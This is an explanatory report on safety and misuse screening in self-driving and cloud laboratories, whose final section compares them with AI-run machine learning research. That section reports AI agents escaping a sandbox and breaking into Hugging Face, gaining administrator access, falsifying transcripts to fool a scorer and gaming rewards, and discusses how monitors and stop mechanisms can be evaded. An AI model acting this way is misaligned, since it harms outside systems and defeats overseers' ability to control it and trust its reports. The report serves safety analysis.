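Misuse screening has two parts. Customer screening checks who is ordering, whether the organisation exists and whether it has a plausible need for the work. Order screening examines the materials, the procedure and the likely product. An order that would be routine from an established pharmaceutical company may warrant a phone call if it comes from a new customer with no traceable address.

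Emerald Cloud Lab's (ECL's) agreement requires customers who want to use a restricted substance to supply the legal documents for it, and prohibits using the laboratory to make illegal substances without the necessary permits. ECL can permanently ban a customer for dangerous, fraudulent or criminal use. If a banned customer returns under a different identity, ECL can seize the money in the new account, but only if it recognises the customer, and an e-mail address is little help in doing so.

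Tobias and Wahab expect commercial cloud laboratories to protect against misuse better than unattended machines with remote access, if only out of self-preservation. This argument is convincing for experiments that could start a serious fire in the laboratory, but the incentive is weaker if the harm would happen elsewhere, after the customer has received the material or the data. ECL's agreement partly reflects this difference. ECL may destroy samples that endanger the laboratory itself or that the law requires it to destroy, but it may also suspend customers over risks to third parties.

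Their review recommends several further safeguards:

- monitoring that detects unauthorised access or the unexpected production of hazardous material,
- a human supervisor who can stop any autonomous experiment,
- reports to the authorities if an AI system tries to hide or falsify what it is doing, and
- common technical standards, which governments might make mandatory if the safeguards prove their worth.

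Tobias and Wahab also want professional bodies such as the Laboratory Safety Institute to publish guides for working safely with self-driving laboratories. They say the scientific literature on these laboratories has not focused on chemical and biological safety, though articles about remote control usually discuss cybersecurity. Their impression is that the leading organisations take safety seriously, but they give no figures on how well any laboratory screens its orders.

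Existing laws apply to much of what a cloud laboratory does. ECL's agreement refers to American export controls and economic sanctions, and to Texas and federal rules on controlled substances. These rules depend on the substance, the customer or the destination, and would also apply to an ordinary laboratory. Neither the agreement nor the review mentions a law or industry agreement specific to cloud laboratories.

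The agreement is inconsistent about where the laboratory is. One clause subjects experiments to Texas law, and another places the facility in California. A customer who needs a permit would have to ask ECL which state's rules apply.

Companies that make synthetic DNA have gone further. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, follow a common protocol for screening customers and the sequences they order. Membership is voluntary. The protocol covers only DNA orders, so it would not apply to a cloud laboratory experiment that uses material the customer already has.

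### Should cloud laboratories screen together?

Common screening could mean that all cloud laboratories apply the same minimum checks, or that they also warn one another about customers they have refused. The case for sharing warnings is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose each of five laboratories recognises a malicious order 80% of the time, and each decides independently. A customer who tries all five has a

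1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

chance that at least one will accept. If the first refusal warned the other four and they all acted on it, the chance would fall to 20%, because the customer would succeed only if the first laboratory made a mistake.

Sharing refusals also spreads mistakes. Suppose each of five laboratories wrongly refuses 2% of honest customers. A customer refused by one can almost certainly find another if the laboratories decide separately, but is shut out of all five if they share refusals. A shared system would therefore need to give reasons, offer a quick appeal and remove warnings shown to be wrong.

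Warnings about refused customers would also miss an experiment divided among several laboratories so that no part looked suspicious. To detect this, the laboratories would have to compare accepted orders, which raises the problem of confidentiality.

A drug company won't want competitors to learn which compounds it is testing, since even a list of ingredients could reveal an unpatented product. ECL's customers already accept that it may inspect their work for safety and disclose it at a government's request, but they have not clearly agreed to let it send their orders to other laboratories. The laboratories could share only the identity of a refused customer and the type of concern, which would expose much less but would not catch orders split among several of them. An independent body could compare full orders, but it would hold trade secrets from across the industry and become a target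 for theft.

The cost of human review depends on what a person has to check. Tobias and Wahab cite ECL's estimate that a customer using a subscription fully can process 46,620 samples a year, compared with 8,880 in a traditional laboratory. Reviewing each sample for five minutes would take about 3,900 hours a year, or roughly two full-time jobs for one customer. Reviewing only each new customer and each new kind of experiment would take far less time. A subscription starts at around $50,000 a month, so a few hours of checks when a customer joins would add little to the price. A small university cloud laboratory might struggle more, because it would need the same expertise but have fewer customers to pay for it.

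The hardest objection to answer is that screening can limit access. Cloud laboratories appeal to researchers who can't afford their own equipment. Tobias and Wahab estimate that equipping a typical laboratory costs about $800,000. Screening that relies on a well-known employer or a long publication record will exclude some of the people who would benefit most. Tobias and Wahab also expect that AI agents may eventually let people with limited scientific training order experiments in plain language, so that the only remaining barriers would be the subscription fee and the cost of materials. Those costs would be more likely to keep out a poor student than a well-funded criminal.

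A laboratory could reduce this problem by matching its checks to the risk of each experiment. Anyone with a verified identity might run familiar procedures on a list of low-risk materials. Customers who wanted to use a new hazardous substance or a restricted one, or to have a physical product returned, would have to explain the purpose and name someone who could vouch for the work. ECL already has extra requirements when a customer sends a hazardous substance it has not handled before, so it could extend this principle to customers and products without a completely new system.

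## What accidents and failures have been reported?

Broad searches of the web and the scientific literature found no public report of an injury, fire or toxic release at a self-driving or cloud laboratory, whether an AI or a person had chosen the experiment. The searches could have missed accidents, because they did not cover inspection files, insurance claims or the full contents of incident databases, and because laboratories have little reason to publicise accidents.

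*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a perspective that later appeared in *Nature Reviews Chemistry*, calls for safeguards against "potential accidents that range from near-misses to catastrophic failures". Researchers have described at least one near miss and many smaller failures. A failure can be in planning, where the chosen experiment is wrong, in execution, where the equipment doesn't carry out the plan, or in sensing, where the software has wrong information about what happened. One event can involve more than one kind, as when a robot drops a vial (execution) and the software carries on as though the vial were in place (sensing).

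### A near miss and a warehouse fire

The clearest near miss comes from Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes building a laboratory there for battery chemicals that react with air. A slightly misaligned robot was pipetting liquid into a plate with 384 narrow wells, and when it went to collect more liquid, it picked up the whole plate.

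Each well holds only 82 microlitres, but dropping a full plate could spill about 31 millilitres. That liquid could have included acetonitrile, a flammable solvent used in the early experiments. The cause was mechanical, and the same thing could have happened whoever had chosen the experiment. Robertson and colleagues present the incident as a reminder that safety checks are important.

Robots can cause serious damage even where no chemistry is being done. ExtremeTech's *Robot Collision Sets London Warehouse Ablaze, Delays Orders* (2021) describes a fire that broke out at a warehouse of the British online grocer Ocado after three robots collided. Ocado had to cancel some customers' orders. A laboratory with several mobile robots has the same collision hazard and may also have flammable solvents nearby.

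### Planning failures

UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, describes a recent planning failure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon model and the Maria platform from the chemistry company Molecule.one proposed a new reaction and planned 384 experiments to test it. Chemists adjusted the plan, and a robotic laboratory carried it out. The reaction failed because two ingredients in nearly all the experiments were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had detected beforehand.

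One of the planned experiments happened to leave out the problematic ingredient, and it worked. The team replaced the ingredient, changed some other conditions and succeeded in 37 of the next 96 attempts.

UA.News mentions no hazard, and "incompatible" here seems to mean that the ingredients stopped the reaction from working, not that they were dangerous together. A dangerous pair could still have passed the same review. One case can't establish how often such mistakes are missed, but this is a rare example from physical experiments of people and AI overlooking the same mistake. Automation also multiplied the mistake, because the robots repeated it in hundreds of experiments. Running four of those experiments first would have given the team an early sign of trouble. If the mixture had been dangerous, a small trial would also have put far less material at risk.

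Checking a plan can introduce new mistakes. AutoLabs' developers found that its unguided review, in which the agent looks for any error, was better at catching wrong amounts. But according to R&D World, it could also add unnecessary steps that put water into the mixture. Usually this would only waste time or dilute a sample, but it would be more serious with lithium hexafluorophosphate, the salt in AutoLabs' tests that has to stay dry.

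A planner can also choose the wrong container. At Argonne, Robertson and colleagues tested battery solvents by hand in two kinds of plastic plate. One solvent, methyl isobutyl ketone, began to dissolve a polystyrene plate almost immediately, and a common battery solvent damaged the same plate over ten days. Two wells of the other plate, made of a more resistant plastic, turned cloudy within ten minutes. An optimiser free to choose among these solvents might therefore propose an experiment that leaks, even if every solvent was on its allow-list. The laboratory would need a rule for each combination of solvent, plate and running time.

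### Execution failures

At A-Lab in Berkeley, experiments run through the night without people. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (*Scientific American*) that the usual causes of a stoppage are a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an ingredient running out. When the robots can't recover by themselves, a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. Sisson does not say how often this happens.

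People also worked during A-Lab's best-known campaign, which ran 353 experiments over 17 days. According to *AI for Science in Space* (2026), they cleaned and restocked the equipment and dealt with hardware faults.

Some execution failures start with a mistake someone makes before the run. *Closing the loop*, which describes a robotic platform for experiments on bacteria, reports that wrong input from users was a consistent source of errors. If someone miscounts the plates or puts one in the wrong place, the robot arm may reach into an empty slot, drop a plate onto another or grab a whole stack. The platform's developers reduced these errors by having a second person check the set-up, sometimes through a camera. They also installed small lasers to show where each item belongs.

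Communication faults can interrupt a correctly set up run. Wu and colleagues, who tested remote repair with a robot arm, say that tasks often halt midway because connected instruments fail to communicate. *Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns* reports a similar problem in ScatterLab, a system that makes nanoparticles and measures them with X-rays. Its pumps sometimes failed to respond during a four-day experiment because of a queue error or a brief loss of WiFi. Five researchers monitored the experiment. If a cooling pump failed this way during a reaction that released heat, someone would have to notice quickly.

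An alert may come too late if a reaction heats itself. The mixture in the earlier heater example passed its temperature limit after about four minutes. The bacterial platform's developers suggest messaging staff if the control software has not responded for more than 10 minutes. A delay of 10 minutes is unlikely to hurt anyone on that platform, although a stoppage often ruins the experiment because the cells keep growing.

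### Sensing failures

A mobile robot in a chemistry laboratory usually continues without checking that each step has worked. *PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains that the robot may drop a vial and carry on. The robot's laser scanner can detect people and large obstacles but not a vial, a contaminated glove or a small spill on the floor.

Their system adds cameras and a gas sensor. While the robot drives, one camera films the 0.7 metres of floor ahead. If the camera or the gas sensor detects a possible hazard, the robot stops and a vision-language model classifies the camera image. The robot continues if the model classifies the scene as safe. Otherwise, the system sends a picture to a chemist and waits for permission. The system made no errors in staged tests on a real robot, but accidental spills and drops are likely to be more varied than the staged ones.

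False alarms matter because each one can stop the work until somebody responds. Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues (2025), in *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories*, tested another camera system, which checks whether a robot has placed a rack correctly. It was right 97.9% of the time. If it were equally accurate for good and bad placements, and 10 of every 1,000 placements were bad, it would catch almost all 10 but also raise about 21 false alarms, so roughly two alarms in three would be false.

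Some faults raise no alarm because they look like real results. In one of Argonne's early tests, air slowly passed through the film that sealed a plate and bleached the coloured solutions from the top down. The researchers were using the loss of colour to measure how quickly the chemicals broke down, so the leak made stable mixtures look unstable. Condensation on the seals also distorted the readings. *AEGIS* (2026), which presents a monitor for pipetting robots, warns that such silent failures corrupt the data, which then affects the planner's later suggestions.

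*AI for Science in Space* therefore recommends separating negative results, invalid evidence and operational failures. The planner should learn from a reaction that runs properly but gives no product, whereas a measurement spoiled by a bubble or a sample dropped by the robot provides no information about the chemistry. The program in the droplet experiment did not make this distinction.

An error in interpreting a measurement can persist long after the run ends. A-Lab's 2023 paper in *Nature* reported dozens of new materials, but outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. A-Lab's team later corrected the paper, including some of its identifications of crystal structures, and the count is now 36 successes among 57 target materials, or 63%. *AEGIS* still gives the older figure of 41 out of 58, and Tobias and Wahab give a success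 rate of 71–74%.

Language models that watch video might catch more failures, but general-purpose models have done badly at this. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LabRobFail*, simulated more than 20,000 robot tasks, some with deliberate faults such as a slipping object, a skipped step or a hazardous mixture. They used simulation because collecting real failures is expensive and hazardous. GPT-5.4's judgements of whether a task had failed were correct in 52.3% of cases, little better than guessing. A model trained on the simulations was correct in 90.8% of cases and identified the moment of failure in 77.2%, compared with 15.9% for GPT-5.4. However, the tests used laboratory scenes that the trained model had already seen.

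### How often do failures happen?

Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia want studies of autonomous laboratories to report each step's error rate, how it fails and whether the system recovers, but few studies do. *RoboDiff* gives some of the best figures, although it describes an older robot that does not choose experiments. The robot loads frozen crystals into an X-ray beam at the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in France.

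| System | What counted as a failure | Failures | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal-loading robot, all of 2015 | A sample lost or not loaded | 272 of 9,872 (nearly 3%) | Samples from many outside users |
| Same robot, last part of 2015 | The same, from detailed logs | 125 of 3,440 (3.6%) | 63 samples lost, 62 put back |
| Mobile robot in Liverpool | A failed pickup or insertion | 0 of 600 | One repeated task for eight hours |
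| A-Lab, corrected count | A target material not made | 21 of 57 (37%) | Includes recipes that did not work |

A-Lab's failures include chemistry that didn't work, while the other rows count only handling errors. People later made two more of A-Lab's targets by regrinding the powders and heating them to a higher temperature. None of the percentages measures how often somebody could have been hurt.

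Small error rates add up over a campaign. The crystal-loading robot in the detailed logs lost 1.8% of its samples. At that rate, a robot would lose an average of 1.7 samples from a batch of 96, and the chance of losing at least one would be more than 80% if the losses are independent. Losing a crystal wastes a researcher's work, but if the robot loses a vial of toxic or flammable liquid, someone has to clean it up, so a laboratory should plan for spills as routine events.

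### Who has to be told?

In the United States, the main federal duties to report laboratory accidents depend on how much harm results. OSHA requires employers to report a work-related death within 8 hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission for treatment within 24 hours. The rule covers employees, so it may not apply to an injury to an unpaid student. Many employers must also keep a log of less severe injuries, but OSHA exempts very small firms and some industries, including colleges and universities.

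Since 2020, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, has had its own rule for reporting accidental releases of hazardous substances into the air. A site's owner or operator must report a release within 8 hours if it causes a death, a hospital admission or at least $1 million of property damage.

Chemists can also report dangerous reactions voluntarily to the CAS Chemical Safety Library. The table applies these arrangements to four invented events.

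| Event | OSHA | CSB | CAS library |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unexpected reaction releases toxic gas, and an employee spends two nights in hospital | Report within 24 hours | Report within 8 hours | Voluntary |
| A flask explodes behind a barrier and destroys a $200,000 robot | No report | No report | Voluntary |
| A robot arm cuts an employee's hand, which needs stitches | Entry in the log, unless exempt | No report | Not a reaction hazard |
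| A robot drops a vial of solvent and nobody is hurt | No report | No report | Not a reaction hazard |

Nobody would have to report the explosion to either agency, although it is the most worrying case for anyone studying AI-chosen experiments. A robotic laboratory could have more explosions than an ordinary one and still report fewer accidents, because nobody stands close enough to be injured. British law is broader because it also requires employers to report certain dangerous occurrences that hurt nobody, such as an explosion or fire that stops normal work for more than 24 hours.

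The CAS library could include some of the missing cases, but it is small. CAS says the library grew from 138 records in early 2020 to more than 500 by spring 2024. Many of the records came from published safety letters and organised efforts to collect reports of old incidents, so the growth does not reflect the number of new accidents. The library keeps submissions confidential, which should make people more willing to contribute.

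Neither federal rule requires an employer to state whether software chose the experiment. Someone might mention it in the written description, but investigators could not reliably search for such cases. The public description of the CAS library lists searches by chemical name, registry number or structure and does not mention AI or robots. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes the Ocado fire. It could include a laboratory accident only if someone made the accident public and submitted it.

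*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* compares the development of these laboratories with that of self-driving cars. Regulators have demanded much more information about the cars. Since 2021, American companies have had to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use. California has also required companies testing such cars to report how far the cars drove and how often a person had to take over. A laboratory could similarly publish how many experiments it ran, who or what chose them, and how often a person had to step in.

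### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a laboratory has run 300 experiments and none has harmed anyone. If every run has the same probability *p* of causing harm, and the runs are independent, the probability of no harm in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also gave the earlier limit on a hazard screen's miss rate. For 300 runs without harm, the limit is about 1%, so the true rate could still be one harmful experiment in every hundred. At that rate, A-Lab's 3,500 samples in a year and a half would have included about 35 harmful ones. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a laboratory would need 30,000 runs without harm, which would take nearly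 13 years at A-Lab's pace.

Runs are rarely independent. The Liverpool robot completed 600 pickups and insertions without a failure, which gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate if each one counts as a separate trial. But the robot did them in 100 identical rounds of six, and if one problem would spoil a whole round, the limit is 3% per round. All the rounds also took place within about eight hours, so the test could not show whether the gripper would wear out after a month.

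Chemistry has the same problem. Suppose the 300 harmless experiments were ten campaigns of 30, each with a different mixture. If the danger depends mainly on the mixture, the laboratory has tested only ten cases. The exact calculation then gives an upper limit of 26% for the share of such mixtures that are dangerous.

Under-reporting raises the limit further. If people report only a share *r* of harmful runs, the limit after *n* = 300 runs without a reported harm is about 3/(*rn*), which is 2% if they report half of the cases and 10% if they report one in ten. The true share is unknown, but it is probably low, because researchers publish campaigns that worked, and one that ended in a small fire may never become a paper. Staff may also fear blame, and they can't report a leak that no sensor or person noticed.

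There appears to be no public count of how many experiments self-driving laboratories have carried out, how many of them an AI chose, or how many involved hazardous chemicals. Without those numbers, nobody can use the absence of known accidents to estimate an accident rate.

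## What does this experience show about governing AI-run machine learning research?

Machine learning research now has a public record of serious incidents involving AI agents, which self-driving laboratories lack. In this research, an agent writes training code, runs it on a cluster of processors, measures the resulting model and chooses what to change next. This resembles the laboratory cycle of design, make, test and analyse, with code in place of chemicals. Applying laboratory safeguards to machine learning research is not an established practice. The case for it is inferred from another field, and some safeguards carry over better than others.

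### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test measured how well the models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses for its public products, and many that couldn't solve their tasks tried to cheat.

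*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part, but once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board quickly joined it. Two of the investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information, and checking OpenAI's own account was outside their scope.

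The misbehaviour began in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that received a spreadsheet task on 8 May without access to the files it needed. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplies software packages. Four days later, another agent used the service to leave a note asking for a missing file, and others began to leave notes too. An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The break-in at Hugging Face began 14 days later.

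On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside evaluator's test environment had internet access by mistake, so the models did not have to escape it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

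Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Other work had to wait until OpenAI could move it to more secure environments, and safety research had priority. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments (tasks paired with software that scores the model's attempts) for several weeks, and some were still awaiting human review at the end of August.

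### How similar are the two settings?

The table compares the two kinds of research on five points.

| | Self-driving laboratories | Machine learning research by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Are the hazards known beforehand? | Often, for familiar substances and reactions | Some are, such as open network access, but tests have missed others |
| How far can the effects reach? | Usually the room or building, depending on the material present | Any computer the agents can reach |
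| How many experiments run? | From about six a day at A-Lab to ten an hour on PoLARIS | Tens of thousands of agents can work at once |
| Can an independent mechanism stop them? | Yes, for example a relief valve | Yes, if the agents can't reach the system that controls it |
| May the planner work against its limits? | An ordinary optimiser can't, but a language-model agent might | Agents have done so |

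The best argument for learning from laboratories is that both kinds of research have failed in similar ways, with somebody noticing an early sign of trouble but nothing requiring them to stop. The researcher injured in Hawaii had carried on after a small ignition the day before. OpenAI's staff saw the alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the alert was one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

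Permitted actions also combined into something harmful. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login for the package service, and that login was all they needed to post their first messages. Checking each request separately would have shown a valid user writing a valid file. Laboratory software can similarly accept two valid commands that together overfill a vial.

Checking the tasks beforehand could have caught some of the problems. The cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that each task has a solution before they run it, which is a kind of hazard screen and takes little effort compared with dealing with an incident. Evaluators can't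 drop every task that no model has solved, though, because a test needs hard tasks to measure new abilities.

Self-driving laboratories and AI-run machine learning research are also beginning to use the same models as planners. Claude Opus 5 chose the samples in the Toronto simulations, and Anthropic's draft hardware standard lets language-model agents operate liquid handlers and robotic arms. A tendency that a model shows in a computing test could therefore matter in a laboratory.

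### Why chemistry may be a poor guide

The main objection to the comparison is that a chemical reaction doesn't adapt to the safeguards around it. Engineers can size a relief valve for the worst credible pressure. An agent can try one route after another until it finds a gap. Suppose a barrier has a flaw that one attempt in 10,000 would find. A laboratory that strains the barrier by accident 300 times has about a 3% chance of hitting the flaw. If 1,200 agents each make 50 attempts, the chance that at least one finds it is

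1 − 0.9999⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%.

OpenAI's agents also shared their discoveries, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others. A safeguard that has worked for years against accidents may therefore fail quickly against agents that search for a way around it.

Some agents also falsified the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but anyone who relied on those transcripts would also have been misinformed. The Toronto campaign provides no evidence about such behaviour. Liu and colleagues report that the agent adjusted its approach after each of the 12 refusals, none of which involved an attempt to get round the checks.

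A failure can also spread much further than in a chemistry laboratory, because its reach depends on which computers the agent can access, and the agent can copy a stolen password any number of times. Cutting off the network limits the damage from a computing experiment, roughly as a small vessel limits the damage from a reaction, but only if no shared service provides another way out.

An experiment in machine learning may also change the planner that runs later ones. The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July used a model that had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI's rebuild of the package service erased the old messages but not whatever the model had learned from using them. Unlike a contaminated flask, which a laboratory can throw away, a model that has learned to cheat may go on to run hundreds of experiments.

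Chemists also know more about their hazards than machine learning researchers do, since there is no equivalent of a hazard table for the behaviour a model may learn. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing internal access to a model for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. Anthropic also acknowledges that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

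The July incidents may exaggerate the danger of routine research, because OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the models to find security flaws and had removed safeguards. OpenAI later repeated its test with the instructions and software of its public products, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But the spreadsheet task in May was routine, and the agent still looked for a forbidden way out. Laboratory experience is therefore a better guide to preventing mistakes than to containing a planner that looks for ways around its limits.

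### How many proposals could people review?

Suppose 30,000 agents, a number of the same order as OpenAI launched, each make one proposal a day. If a person needs five minutes to read each one, review takes

30,000 × 5 / 60 = 2,500 hours a day.

Having people review every proposal would take about 2,500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 300 people. If software referred only 1% of the proposals to a person, review would take 25 hours a day, which three or four people could manage.

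One proposal a day is a low estimate, because an agent acts far more often than it proposes a new experiment. If each of the 30,000 agents made 465 tool calls a day, the Toronto agent's total for its main campaign, they would make about 14 million calls a day. Only software could check that many, and it would have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one call in 10,000, people would receive about 1,400 false alarms a day and spend 116 hours on them.

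Anthropic had a similar problem. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each one the software flagged. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. This is more direct evidence than the studies of radiologists and peer reviewers, although Anthropic doesn't report how often reviewers made this mistake or why.

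Automatic checks also cost money. OpenAI puts the computing cost of its new monitoring at 20%, according to The Next Web. A laboratory that checks one experiment an hour would hardly notice the cost of the software, but a company that trains large models would have a strong incentive to reduce it.

### Stopping a run

A machine learning experiment is in some ways easier to stop than a chemical one. A paused training run doesn't overheat, and developers save copies of the model as they go. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier copy. This works only for effects inside the company, though, because nobody can reliably recall data or passwords that agents have already sent elsewhere.

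Agents must also be unable to disable the stop mechanism. A rupture disk needs no software, but a stop command depends on computers that agents may be able to take over. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI now places one set of network controls around each isolated environment and another around the whole cluster, so that a single break-in should not defeat both. It is also adding controls that prevent an experiment from changing its own network boundaries. The closest equivalent to a rupture disk would be a network connection or power supply that staff can cut by hand.

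Someone also has to decide to use the stop. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued while its meaning was unclear.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an hour could pass before anyone has to pause a run. That is far quicker than the response in June, but within a few hours of the first message on the July board, more than 50 agents had joined it and sent over a thousand messages. OpenAI is therefore working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds. At the end of August, it was also still developing a tool to halt all tests of a particular kind at once.

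OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI already knew what to look for. The monitoring depends on agents continuing to write down what they are doing.

### A campaign with limits for a machine learning agent

Suppose a researcher wants an agent to reduce the errors a small language model makes by changing its learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of training data alters the model. She could approve a campaign with limits like these, which are an invented adaptation of laboratory practice:

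- Objective: fewer errors on one fixed test. A separate program does the scoring.
- Compute budget: 40 runs of up to 50 GPU-hours each, or 2,000 in total. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. The software that allocates processors enforces the limit.
- Model size: at most one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- Datasets: two named datasets that the agent can read but not alter. It has no access to the test answers.
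- Network access: none. A person copies the necessary software packages into the environment beforehand.
- Permitted tools: a text editor, a programming language and one approved training program. The agent can't start other agents, create accounts or edit the log.
- Use of results: the trained models stay in one place, and using them anywhere else needs a new approval.

The agent may choose any learning rate and run all 40 experiments without asking again. It must get approval again to use a larger model, a third dataset, any network access or more than 2,000 GPU-hours. The software should pause the campaign if it blocks an attempt to reach the network, or if the error rate suddenly falls from 20% to 1%, which might mean the agent has found the test answers.

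As in the laboratory, some changes matter more than others. Twenty more runs of the same kind would raise the budget to 3,000 GPU-hours but probably add little danger, so a quick confirmation may be enough. A model ten times as large might do things the small one couldn't, even if training it used less than the approved total. A limit on total compute therefore can't replace the limit on model size.

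These limits cover what the agent can use, but not what a model may learn from its training. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that the company had identified as open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. Flawed environments made up a far larger share of the training than they normally would, and another language model simulated the results of every action. Still, a campaign could train a model on all 80 environments without exceeding any limit on compute, data or network access.

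The researcher therefore needs to screen the tasks as well, for example by checking that each one has a solution and that the agent can't earn a high score by cheating. Anthropic also recommends that, before the real test, evaluators have the model try to escape from the environment under close supervision, preferably inside a second isolated environment. The model's instructions should state the boundary as a rule, such as "You should not access the internet". If they instead state that there is no internet, and this is wrong, the model may treat real systems as part of the exercise.

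An approved environment may also need another review later. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in over 10% of them, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before use. This resembles the Molecular Foundry's triggers for reevaluation, but on a much larger scale.

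### Safety cases for training

Developers could also be required to justify a training run before starting or continuing it. One method is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the long use of safety cases in safety-critical industries and examines their use in deciding whether to deploy advanced AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends them to AI development, including training.

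The extension matters because OpenAI intended the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack only for internal research. A safety case required only before public release would not have covered it.

A safety case for another week of training might claim that the model can't affect anything outside its training cluster. The developer would need evidence that the model had tried and failed to escape under supervision, that the monitor had caught planted violations, and that staff had stopped a similar run within a stated time. The developer would also have to list the changes that would invalidate the argument, such as giving the model a new tool.

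This evidence would go out of date faster than most chemical evidence, because a model that can't escape today may be able to after another week of training. The developer would have to repeat the tests during the training run and pause it if the results changed.

OpenAI has adopted parts of this approach. In August it kept its largest run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather more evidence about the model's behaviour. In September it described an evaluation that its Astra model must pass before wider use inside the company. That evaluation controls who can use a trained model, so it doesn't replace a justification for training it.

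OpenAI also judges its own evidence. An internal group assesses the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, and a board committee oversees them. American laboratories have similar freedom to decide which chemical work needs prior approval, but a mistake in that work is less likely to affect people far away, so the case for an outside reviewer is stronger in machine learning.

### How well does the evidence support each lesson?

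The ratings below concern how well each laboratory practice would carry over to machine learning research. They are judgements, because the evidence is mostly from single campaigns and companies' accounts of their own incidents.

| Lesson | Support | Main evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put checks outside the agent | Strong | Incidents at two companies where checks were missing or had only one layer; a separate service in Toronto refused three requests | Nobody knows how many layers are enough |
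| Give the agent bounded authority | Moderate | Physical laboratory campaigns stayed within their limits | The laboratory agents did not try to get round them |
| Report incidents and near misses | Moderate | OpenAI had warnings weeks before the break-in | No measurement of how many incidents reporting prevents |
| Require approval for changed limits | Limited | A limit changed outside approval in Toronto; Anthropic found many faults when it reviewed its environments again | No comparison with research that lacks the rule |
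| Test the stops | Limited | OpenAI's staff had an alert but did not stop the test | No published results from drills |

The rating for stops is low because of a lack of trials, not because the argument for them is weak. A company could fill this gap with a drill, which, like the water test of a reactor, doesn't need a real emergency. Staff could start a few hundred harmless agents, trigger an alert at a random time, measure how long the last one takes to stop and check whether any restart.

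A laboratory could test bounded authority in a similar way. Staff could give an agent an impossible task on a simulated instrument, such as measuring a sample that doesn't exist, and see whether it reports the problem or looks for a way around the limits. Anthropic has added a test like this for its own models, using a misconfigured task with no permitted solution. The Toronto software would be a good candidate for the laboratory test because Liu and colleagues have already connected it to a simulated instrument.

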